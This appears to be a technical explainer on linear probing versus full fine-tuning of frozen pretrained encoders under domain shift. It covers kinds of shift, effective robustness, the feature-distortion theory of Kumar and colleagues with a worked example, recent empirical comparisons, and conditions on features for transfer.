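# Linear heads on frozen pretrained encoders for accuracy under domain shift

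## Frozen encoders, linear heads and domain shift

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a paragraph of text, into a fixed-length list of numbers. Its weights come from earlier training on a large and usually general dataset. Someone with a new classification task can reuse the encoder without retraining it by running the labelled examples through it and fitting a linear classifier to the outputs. The encoder is then frozen, its output for an input x is the feature vector z, and the classifier is a linear head. Fitting only the head takes little compute, but its accuracy on data unlike the training examples is harder to predict. A head fitted on X-rays from one hospital may lose accuracy at another, though it may still be more accurate there than a network retrained in full.

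### The softmax head

For a task with K classes, the head has one weight vector w_k and one bias b_k per class. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

If the weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the head computes p(y|x) = softmax(Wz + b). ResNet-50, a widely used image network, outputs 2,048 features, so a ten-class head on it has 20,490 parameters, compared with more than 23 million in the encoder.

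Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Dividing the probability of class k by that of class j cancels the denominator and leaves

log [p(k|x) / p(j|x)] = (w_k − w_j) · z + (b_k − b_j).

Adding the same vector c to every class's weights adds c · z to every logit. This amount depends on the input but is the same for all classes, so the factor exp(c · z) cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11. A single class's weight vector therefore can't be interpreted by itself. In a two-class task, the head reduces to one direction, w_1 − w_2, and one threshold. Similarly, a domain shift that changes the features in a way that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a shift along w_k − w_j moves examples towards or across the boundary between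 classes k and j.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat this freedom together with a second one, the choice of coordinates for z. Multiplying all the features by an invertible matrix and compensating in W leaves every score unchanged. Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions, two networks whose linear heads give identical scores must have features that differ only by such a matrix. For a linear head, it therefore matters which classes some linear function of z can separate, while the individual numbers in z matter little.

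### Linear probing, full fine-tuning and the zero-shot head

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the classifier as a head v applied to an encoder with parameters B, which pretraining has left at the value B_0. In linear probing B stays at B_0 and training adjusts v alone. In full fine-tuning, gradient descent starts from B_0 and updates B and v together. (Interpretability researchers also fit linear probes, to find out what information a layer holds; here the probe's predictions are the purpose.)

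In linear probing, the encoder is fixed and fitting the head by logistic regression is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Fine-tuning is not convex, and its result depends on the initial weights. It can adapt the features to the task, which linear probing cannot do, but it can also cause feature distortion, in which the features change a lot in directions the training data cover and not at all in others.

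A zero-shot head needs no labelled images, but it requires a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image's features are similar to those of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To build a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and passes it through the text encoder. The resulting text embeddings, often averaged over several phrasings, form a weight matrix with one embedding per class (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*). This matrix serves as a linear head without any fitting, and both encoders stay frozen. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the classifier as a multinomial logistic regression with features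 and weights of length one, no bias, and a temperature that rescales the logits.

### Kinds of domain shift

A domain here is a joint probability distribution over inputs x and labels y. It factors as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y), and a shift between source and target domains is conventionally named after the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and must then classify cartoons. Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the distribution of examples within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a medical example in which a classifier is trained on a study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, then applied to the general population.

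In subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups in the data change while the distribution P_g of each group g stays fixed. The source domain mixes the groups in proportions α_g and the target domain in proportions β_g. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, reports a land-use classifier for satellite images that reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Its overall accuracy must fall as the share of African images rises. Average accuracy over groups is never lower than worst-group accuracy, so a classifier does well under every possible mixture exactly when its worst-group accuracy is high. The groups are often combinations of a class with some incidental property, such as the background of a picture. If that property predicts the label in the training data but not in the target domain, it is a spurious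 feature.

Finally, the labelling rule can change. This is called concept shift, and it means that p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, which was redefined using criteria about organ dysfunction instead of inflammation. The same patient record could get a different label after the change.

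Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change, and Butler and colleagues regard mixtures as the normal case in healthcare. They also list a kind that is important for images, in which p(y) stays the same and p(x|y) changes, as when two hospitals' scanners render the same disease differently. A move from photographs to sketches fits that description. It also fits the definition of covariate shift if the image fully determines the label, because p(y|x) then cannot change. One dataset can therefore reasonably be placed in both categories.

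The definitions refer to the input x, but a linear head on a frozen encoder receives only the features z. If the encoder gives a sketch of a wolf nearly the same features as a photograph of a husky, then p(y|z) can differ between the two domains, as if the labelling rule had changed, even though p(y|x) is the same in both.

### What the target domain supplies

The possible remedies depend on what one has from the target domain before the classifier goes into use.

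Sometimes no data from the target domain is available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call this setting domain generalization and note that every method for it must assume some regularity that holds in both the training domains and the unseen one. In their version, researchers have labelled data from several source domains, so they can hold one out and test on it.

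In other cases, known as domain adaptation, target inputs are available without labels. One can then compare the two input distributions and give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. If the shift is purely a label shift, one can also recover the new class proportions by counting how often an existing classifier predicts each class and correcting for its error rates on source data. However, one cannot detect a changed labelling rule from unlabelled data, because relabelling every cat picture as a dog, for example, would leave the inputs unchanged.

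*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) directly tests this limit on a shift detector for pretrained models of tabular data. Permuting the class labels of the evaluation data made accuracy collapse but left the detection rate at its no-shift level. Skewing the class proportions barely changed accuracy, but the detector still responded wherever the inputs had shifted substantially. The presence or absence of an alarm on unlabelled data is therefore weak evidence about accuracy.

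With a few target labels, say ten per class, a researcher can detect a changed labelling rule and refit the head to some extent. A researcher who fits the head on source data but chooses the regularisation strength by target accuracy has also used target labels, though this is easy to overlook. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept results obtained this way as a valid benchmark. The extreme case is an oracle head, a linear head fitted with target labels to measure the accuracy that the frozen features make possible. Nobody without those labels could deploy it.

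### The recurring test sets

All the standard test sets include target labels, which experimenters need for scoring. The experimenters' protocol, not the dataset, therefore determines which of these data situations a result belongs to.

Many of the image experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, describe the five variants that usually serve as its target domains:

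- ImageNet-V2 repeats the collection of the original test images, with small differences in the crowdsourcing process.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, at unusual rotations and from unusual viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A holds unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly.

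DomainNet contains the same object categories in several styles; Kumar and colleagues train on its sketches and test on photographs, clip art and paintings. BREEDS regroups ImageNet so that source and target contain different subclasses of the same class. In its Living-17 task, for example, the bear class contains black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in testing. In FMoW (*Functional Map of the World*), the task is to classify land use in satellite images, and the domains are years and regions. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, bundles seven image datasets, including DomainNet. Each dataset has several domains, and the experimenter holds out one for testing.

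Waterbirds, the standard example of a dataset with a spurious feature, consists of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds placed on backgrounds of land or water. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3,498 of its 4,795 training images show landbirds on land, the largest group, and only 56 show waterbirds on land, the smallest. A classifier that used only the background would label most of the training images correctly.

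### ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and effective robustness

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the source domain, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a target domain. The two can differ widely. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified 98% of the CIFAR-10 test images but 82% of those in STL, a separate dataset with nearly the same classes.

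OOD accuracy alone does not show whether a method copes well with the shift, because a classifier that is better at the source task is usually better on the target too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two effects. One takes a set of baseline models, measures both accuracies for each, and fits a curve β that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that prediction:

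ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The relation between the two accuracies is close to a straight line once both are on the logit scale, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). The baseline is therefore

β(a) = expit(w · logit(a) + b),

in which expit is the inverse of logit, and linear regression on the baseline models supplies the numbers w and b.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Let the fit give w = 1 and b = −0.5. For two hypothetical models that Taori and colleagues use as an illustration, it runs as follows:

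| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| logit of ID accuracy | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| after adding b | 0.89 | 1.70 |
| predicted OOD accuracy | 70.8% | 84.5% |
| actual OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| effective robustness | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Model B is still slightly more accurate on the target domain, so it would be the better of the two to deploy there. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the plain change in OOD accuracy from an intervention, and ask that a useful intervention improve both measures.

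The baseline fits real models well. Across 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that the line explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. ImageNet-A is an exception because its images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. Weaker models therefore score near chance, stronger ones improve steeply, and the line has a kink. CLIP's zero-shot heads are well above the baseline. Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. "In-distribution" is a loose term for these heads because they never had a source domain, so Wortsman and colleagues use "reference distribution" instead. This looseness also affects the measurements. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training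 Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that changing the ID test set can reverse which group of models appears more robust.

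## Deciding whether to freeze or fine-tune

Full fine-tuning usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy than linear probing, so researchers who tested on other domains mostly fine-tuned too. Kumar and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can be the wrong choice when the target domain differs a lot from the source and the pretrained features already suit both. They start their explanation with a model small enough to solve by hand.

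### Why fine-tuning changes features unevenly

In this model, the encoder is a k × d matrix B that turns an input x with d coordinates into k features. The head is a vector v of k weights, and the output is a single number, f(x) = vᵀBx. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y the correct outputs, and write r = XBᵀv − Y for the errors on the training data. The loss is the sum of squared errors, ‖r‖², and its gradients are

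∇_v = 2BXᵀr

∇_B = 2vrᵀX

Linear probing follows only the first gradient, while fine-tuning follows both. In the second, X stands at the right-hand end, so every row of the encoder's gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Now take a direction u that is orthogonal to all the training inputs, so that Xu = 0. Then

∇_B u = 2vrᵀXu = 0,

and no gradient step changes Bu. However long training runs, the encoder maps u to the same features as before, while the features of the training inputs move. This is feature distortion in its purest form. It does harm because a single head serves both kinds of input: training fits the head to the features that moved, and the classifier then applies it to those that did not.

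If the gradient steps are very small, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout fine-tuning, which ties the head v to the encoder B. With a single feature, v² and |B|², the squared length of B, both change at the rate −4vBXᵀr, so their difference stays constant. The head therefore cannot grow unless the features grow too.

### A worked example

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the true rule is y = 1.6x₁ + 1.2x₂, with coefficients w = (1.6, 1.2). Pretraining has found the perfect feature direction, B₀ = (0.8, 0.6), which is w/2. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, so they carry information only about the first coefficient, 1.6.

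Linear probing fits v so that 0.8v = 1.6, which gives v = 2. The fitted rule is 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). This rule is correct everywhere, including on the second axis, where there was no training data, because the frozen features have the correct ratio between the two coordinates.

Fine-tuning from a head of zero takes a different route. The second coordinate of B stays at 0.6, by the argument above. The quantity v² − |B|² starts at 0 − 1 = −1 and keeps that value. If b is the first coordinate of B at the end of training, then

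vb = 1.6 and v² − b² − 0.36 = −1.

The solution is b ≈ 1.40 and v ≈ 1.15, so the fitted rule is about (1.6, 0.69). It makes no error on the training axis, but for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.69 when the correct answer is 1.2. Training stretched the feature along the first axis from 0.8 to 1.40, so a head of 1.15 fits that axis, but fitting the second axis still requires a head of 2.

Stopping earlier would not have helped. The head v rises steadily from 0 to 1.15, and the prediction for (0, 1) is always 0.6v, so it is closest to 1.2 at the end. Starting from v = 2 would have helped, because the training error would then be zero and training would not change the weights. This is why the head is fitted first and fine-tuning comes afterwards, as a later section covers.

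### The lower bound on OOD error

The general result, Theorem 3.3 in the paper, applies to any number of features. Let v\* and B\* be the correct head and encoder, with w\* = B\*ᵀv\*, and let v₀ be the head at the start of fine-tuning. Let R₀ be the set of input directions to which the pretrained features respond (the row space of B₀), S the subspace that the training inputs span, and S⊥ the directions orthogonal to S. Then at every moment of fine-tuning,

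√L_OOD ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

L_OOD is the mean squared error in the target domain. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over target inputs. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), is positive only if those inputs span the whole input space, including directions absent from the training data. In the theorem, a positive σ_min(Σ) represents a large shift.

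The feature error ε measures how far B₀ is from B\* after the rotation that best aligns them. It enters the bound with a minus sign, so worse features weaken the bound. This is because the proof cannot rule out that errors added by fine-tuning could in principle cancel the encoder's original errors, and it does not mean that bad features are safer.

The head misalignment φ measures how wrong the initial head is:

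φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

When the head is zero, φ equals ‖v\*‖². A random head is unlikely to have the right component along v\*, so its φ is usually large too.

The remaining term depends on the largest principal angle between R₀ and S⊥. The cosine of this angle is the smallest length a unit vector in R₀ can have after it is projected onto S⊥. If the cosine is zero, some feature direction lies entirely within the training subspace, and the bound gives no information. With a single feature, fine-tuning would in that case only rescale it, which the head can undo. If the cosine is positive, inputs outside the training subspace can produce every combination of feature values.

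The proof supposes that fine-tuning does well everywhere and derives a condition on the initial head. Outside the training subspace the features have not changed, so low error there forces the current head v to be close to v\*. Low error overall also means that Bᵀv is close to w\*, and hence so is Bᵀv\*. Multiplying the constant matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ by v\* on both sides gives

(v₀·v\*)² − ‖B₀ᵀv\*‖² = (v·v\*)² − ‖Bᵀv\*‖².

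With good pretrained features, the two subtracted terms are both close to ‖w\*‖² and cancel, leaving (v₀·v\*)² ≈ (v\*·v\*)², or φ ≈ 0. So if the initial head was misaligned, the fine-tuned model must be wrong either on the training subspace or outside it.

In the worked example, ε = 0, the cosine is 0.6, φ = 4 and ‖w\*‖ = 2. If the target inputs vary equally in all directions (Σ is the identity matrix), the bound is 0.6 × 4/9 ≈ 0.27, and the actual root-mean-square error is 0.51. These figures are only illustrative, because the proof drops constant factors and the theorem formally requires more input dimensions than the example has. A low bound also doesn't guarantee a low error. An initial head of −2 also gives φ = 0, yet fine-tuning from there ends at (1.6, −1.2).

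Kumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the OOD error of linear probing that is proportional to ε. As the features become closer to perfect, this error goes to zero, while that of fine-tuning does not. Fine-tuning does better on source data because it can correct slightly wrong features until a head fits the training data exactly, which no head can do on the uncorrected features. The theory therefore predicts higher ID accuracy for fine-tuning and higher OOD accuracy for probing.

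### The ten-shift experiment

Kumar and colleagues then compared freezing with fine-tuning on real networks, with six source datasets and ten target sets. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50 encoders for the rest, each with pretraining suited to the task. Some of the ResNet-50s were pretrained with MoCo, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. The researchers chose learning rates, stopping times and regularisation by accuracy on held-out source data, and used target data only for evaluation.

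Average ID accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for linear probing. Average OOD accuracy was 59.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for probing, as the theory predicts. The individual target sets differ widely:

| Target set | Source | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, other styles | DomainNet sketches | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | CLIP | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
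| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | CLIP | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | CLIP | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| FMoW, Africa and Europe | FMoW, North America | MoCo on satellite images | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| STL | CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30, new subclasses | Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
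| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | CLIP | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the 6.9-point gap. On the other seven sets, probing is ahead by about 1.2 points on average. It is ahead by 2.5 to 5.9 points on five of them, but CIFAR-10.1 pulls the average down. Freezing therefore typically gains a few points in this experiment, and gains of around 20 points are exceptions.

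All three of the large gaps come from CLIP encoders, whose pretraining covered many styles of image. The encoder matters even when the data stay the same. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues replaced the MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 with a CLIP ResNet-50, and the advantage of probing grew from 4.4 to 11.3 points. (A later section compares CLIP's zero-shot head with a fitted one.)

DomainNet has the largest gap but is the least clear evidence for a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, because fine-tuning was also less accurate on the source sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small. Fine-tuning also moved the features of source images 40 to 110 times farther on DomainNet than on the four other datasets they measured. Those four used different encoders, so the distances are not strictly comparable, but such a large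 difference suggests that fine-tuning damaged the features generally on DomainNet.

### When fine-tuning wins

The theory's case for freezing requires good features and a large shift. The worked example shows why the features matter if pretraining had found the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Linear probing keeps the ratio in the frozen features even when it is wrong, so fitting the training axis would need v = 1.6/0.6 ≈ 2.67 and give the rule (1.6, 2.13). Fine-tuning from zero would end near (1.6, 0.96), which is much closer to the true second coordinate of 1.2.

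Kumar and colleagues tested this condition on Living-17 with MoCo-v1, an earlier encoder whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Both methods lost accuracy, but fine-tuning now beat probing both ID (96% vs. 92%) and OOD (71% vs. 66%).

CIFAR-10.1 tests the second condition. It replicates CIFAR-10's collection process as closely as possible, so the shift is small, and fine-tuning's in-distribution advantage carries over to the new test set. A small shift probably also explains why fine-tuning won on ImageNet-V2, the other set where it did better.

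A further experiment tested whether fine-tuning did worse only because it had run for too long. The researchers chose its learning rate and stopping time by accuracy on the target data, and chose the regularisation for probing in the same way. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, so most of the gap remained. Fine-tuning overtook probing only on FMoW, by 40.2% to 37.1%. Both results required target labels to choose the settings.

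### How far the theory carries over

The theorem concerns regression with a two-layer linear network, where fine-tuning leaves features unchanged in some directions. Real encoders are deep and nonlinear. In a deep network, the same weights process every image, so a training step on sketches also alters the features of photographs. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17 and found an average distance of 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. The target features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the source features. On FMoW, the target features moved farther than the source features. Uneven change therefore plausibly explains part of the loss of accuracy in real networks, but these measurements do not show that it explains all of it.

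The theoretical comparison between freezing and fine-tuning holds only in the limit of near-perfect features. Except in a special case with Gaussian data, the theory gives no threshold for how good an encoder must be, and the encoder's feature error ε is unknown in practice. The theory also assumes that one rule, v\*ᵀB\*x, is correct in both domains. Under concept shift, or if the source data contain a spurious feature, freezing the encoder does not prevent the head from learning the wrong rule.

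### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons cover more fields, but few follow the original design. That design trains a linear head on a frozen encoder, fine-tunes a copy of the same encoder on the same source labels, and tests both models on a different domain.

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, tested on real shifts in six sets of medical scans. The task was segmentation, which means labelling every point of a 3D scan. In one dataset the training scans were CT and the test scans MRI; in others the imaging site or the severity of the disease changed. Their method, MaskGen, trains a segmentation network (a U-Net) on the scan together with features from a frozen encoder called anatomix. During training it randomly hides some of these inputs, so that the network cannot rely on the scan alone. The scores below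 are Dice scores, which measure overlap with the correct segmentation on a scale up to 100:

| Method | AMOS (CT to MRI) | BraTS (new MRI sequence) | CoW (CT to MR angiography) | HVSMR (severe disease) | PanDG (new imaging phase) | Prostate (new site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net on the scan alone | 57.4 | 38.9 | 24.6 | 63.6 | 25.3 | 83.0 |
| anatomix, fully fine-tuned | 56.8 | 37.7 | 17.3 | 64.6 | 23.7 | 84.2 |
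| anatomix, only its decoder fine-tuned | 57.2 | 39.5 | 18.5 | 63.2 | 27.7 | 83.8 |
| MaskGen with frozen anatomix features | 67.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 65.8 | 46.0 | 84.7 |

Full fine-tuning scored below MaskGen on all six datasets, though on HVSMR and Prostate the difference was about the size of the standard errors or smaller. It was also little better than the U-Net without pretrained features, and worse on CoW, so the benefit of pretraining had largely disappeared on new domains.

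This supports the idea that fine-tuning on source labels can destroy something useful, but it is weak evidence for linear heads because MaskGen's U-Net has 36.9 million parameters and also receives the raw scan. The model in the third row keeps anatomix's own encoder frozen and trains only the decoder, yet it scores close to full fine-tuning, so freezing weights was not sufficient. Diaz and colleagues also found that a U-Net on the frozen features alone did not reliably beat one on the scans.

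*Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (Pant, 2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of two pretrained encoders, Prithvi and TerraMind, for mapping farm fields from satellite data in six countries. Each version was trained with the same convolutional decoder and scored by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random field pixel above a random non-field pixel. Within a country, the frozen and fine-tuned versions were equivalent to within 0.02 in 9 of 12 cases. The clear exception was Kenya, where only about 0.1% of pixels were fields and the frozen version scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower.

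The domain shift in this study comes from training in one country and testing in another. Under that shift, the frozen encoders beat the fine-tuned ones only after Pant excluded Kenya, in an analysis he labels exploratory. Over all 30 pairs of countries, a U-Net trained from scratch had the highest AUROC, ahead of both the frozen and the fine-tuned encoders. Pant also fitted a linear head to frozen Prithvi features, but he compared it with fine-tuning only within countries, where it never beat fine-tuning and trailed by at most 0.03.

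In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested linear heads under a large domain shift in detecting AI-generated images. They trained the heads on real images and the output of a single generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tested them on images from social media and internet forums. A head on DINOv3, a recent encoder trained without labels, averaged 94.0% accuracy over four such test sets, compared with 85.0% for the best specialised detector. The same type of head on DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, scored 63.6%, so the success depended on the encoder. The 9-point lead does not measure the effect of freezing, because the specialised detectors were different models. Zhou and colleagues do report that LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices, degraded the encoders' general features.

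Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result in favour of fine-tuning in *Infra-Bench CLS*, a study of classifying satellite images of infrastructure such as airports, power plants and substations. Fine-tuning beat a linear head for every encoder they could fine-tune. DINOv3 had the best linear head, with a macro F1 (which combines precision and recall for each class, then averages over classes) of 37.6%, and rose to 57.9% with fine-tuning. A small ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 39.2%, above every linear head in the study. Fine-tuning was also better when labels were scarce. With 30% of the training data, DINOv3 scored 52.5% fine-tuned and 34.6% with a linear head.

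The shift in this benchmark is mild. Guthrie and colleagues divided the world into 200 km by 200 km blocks and assigned each to either training or test data, but every continent appears in both. They did not test on a held-out continent, season or sensor. The set-up also put frozen features at a disadvantage. Prithvi received images at 10 m resolution after pretraining at 30 m, and another encoder, CROMA, received only 6 of its 12 expected colour bands. Fine-tuning, unlike a linear head, can adapt to such mismatches. All the linear heads used one fixed learning rate, whereas the fine-tuning settings varied by model. Even so, a gap of 20 points for the best encoder suggests that the classes were not linearly separable in its features.

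*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) likewise reports that linear probing had the lowest validation AUC of the adaptation strategies it compared, at 59.5%. It describes no domain shift for that experiment, so the result concerns only in-distribution accuracy.

Other studies show that changing the encoder can improve accuracy under real shifts if the training signal contains more than source labels. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) fine-tuned a general image encoder on labelled blood cells from one target scanner, then fitted a new linear head on the source data. On one target dataset, Raabin, macro F1 rose by 0.321. It rose by 0.325 when the fine-tuning data came from a different scanner, so much of the gain probably came from learning about blood cells, which the encoder's pretraining had not covered. The theory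 also favours fine-tuning when pretrained features are weak, as they were here, but the extra labels make this a different comparison from one that uses source data alone.

In pathology, the extra signal can train an encoder to produce features that depend less on where a tissue slide was scanned. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested this approach on slides from five centres absent from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the features grouped by the presence of cancer instead of by centre. Eight of ten encoders also ranked higher on THUNDER, a general pathology benchmark. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports better robustness for every encoder it tested, although the predicted probabilities became less reliable for several of them. Both results are compatible with those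 of Kumar and colleagues, because their theory concerns fine-tuning on the source task's labels with a poorly initialised head. One can adapt an encoder for invariance first, then freeze it and fit a linear head.

### A rule for choosing

Linear probing is the better starting point if all the labels come from the source domain, the target domain looks clearly different, and the encoder was pretrained on data similar to both domains. Fine-tuning is better if the target data will closely resemble the training data, or if the encoder's pretraining data included little that resembles the task.

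In-distribution accuracy helps with this choice only when the gap is very large. A linear head that trails fine-tuning by 20 points on source data probably lacks the features it needs, but a smaller deficit doesn't show which method will be more accurate on the target domain. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, linear probing trailed fine-tuning by 7.4 points on FMoW's source region but was more accurate on the other continents. With MoCo-v1 on Living-17, it trailed by 4 points on the source data and was also less accurate on the new subclasses. If a labelled sample from the target domain is available, a better guide is to train both versions on the source data and compare them on that sample. If they are about equally accurate, the frozen version has the advantage of needing less compute to train.

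## What the features must be like for a head to work in a new domain

In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, linear probing did well because one linear rule on the features was correct in both domains and the source data were enough to find it. Pretrained features do not always meet both requirements. Sometimes a suitable rule exists, but the source data are not enough to find it.

### Separable classes and transferable heads

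An encoder with two features is enough to show the difference. Suppose the source domain is photographs, the target domain is sketches, and each domain contains one kind of dog and one kind of cat. A positive score w · z + b means "dog", and both heads in the table have b = 0.

| Example | Features | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
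| Source cat | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Target dog | (−0.5, 3) | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.4 |
| Target cat | (−3, 3) | −3 | −2.1 |

The max-margin head, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest source examples, has weights (1, 0) and classifies half the target examples correctly. A head with weights (1, 0.3) classifies them all correctly, as would one with any second weight between 1/6 and 1. The second feature is zero for both source examples, so the second weight has no effect on their scores. Maximizing the margin keeps this weight as small as possible, which makes it zero. Gradient descent from zero also leaves it there, because each update is a weighted sum of the source features.

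With other features, no single head is correct in both domains. If the two target examples swap positions, a line can still separate dogs from cats within each domain. But any head that is correct on the source gives the first feature a positive weight, so it scores the target cat above the target dog.

*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines linear separability as the existence of a linear classifier that can tell the groups of features apart, and linear transferability as a head trained on source labels also being accurate on the target. In its example, the source domain contains Brittany dogs and Persian cats, and the target contains bulldogs and tabby cats. High accuracy on the source is evidence only of separability in the source. An oracle head measures separability in the target, and a later section uses it to find the cause of errors.

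### The support theorem

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out which features guarantee success in a new domain. They assume unlimited source data, so that no error comes from a small training set, and they allow the classifier on top of the features to be any function. Many functions may achieve the lowest possible source risk (expected loss). Ruan and colleagues judge an encoder by the one among them that does worst on the target, averaged over pairs of source and target domains. They prove that an encoder is optimal by this measure if and only if it meets two conditions:

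- **Shared predictor:** a single function of the features achieves the lowest possible risk in all domains at once.
- **Matching support:** p(z) has the same support in every domain, meaning that the same feature vectors have non-zero probability.

With such features, training on one source domain gives the same target risk as training on the target domain itself with the raw inputs. Matching support is a weaker requirement than matching the whole distribution, because the feature vectors may still occur with different frequencies in different domains. Domain-adversarial training aims to match the whole distribution by training the encoder until a second classifier cannot tell which domain an example came from.

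The theorem assumes that the best prediction for an input is the same in every domain that contains it, which is a form of covariate shift. It also assumes that the same set of best predictions occurs in every domain. When the loss is the error rate, this means that every class appears in every domain.

The two conditions are sufficient because a classifier with the lowest source risk makes the best prediction at every feature vector that occurs in the source. If a shared predictor exists, those predictions are also best in the target. If the supports also match, the target contains no other feature vectors.

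Both conditions are also necessary. Without a shared predictor, even the best classifier loses accuracy in at least one domain, as in the earlier example of the wolf and the husky. Without matching support, some target examples have feature vectors that never occur in the source, so predictions on them do not affect the source risk. If 30% of target examples are like this, one of the classifiers with the lowest source risk gets them all wrong.

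A linear head's predictions at new points depend on the weights it learned from old ones. Take a single feature with source dogs at 1, source cats at −1 and a target dog at 5. Any linear head that separates the source classes will label the target dog correctly, whereas an unrestricted classifier could call it a cat without making any source error. Ruan and colleagues therefore expect a restricted class of classifiers to need a weaker condition than matching supports. But the restriction also removes part of the guarantee. The shared predictor may be a curved function that no linear head can represent. The best linear approximation to it then depends on how often each feature vector occurs, so it can differ between domains even when the supports match.

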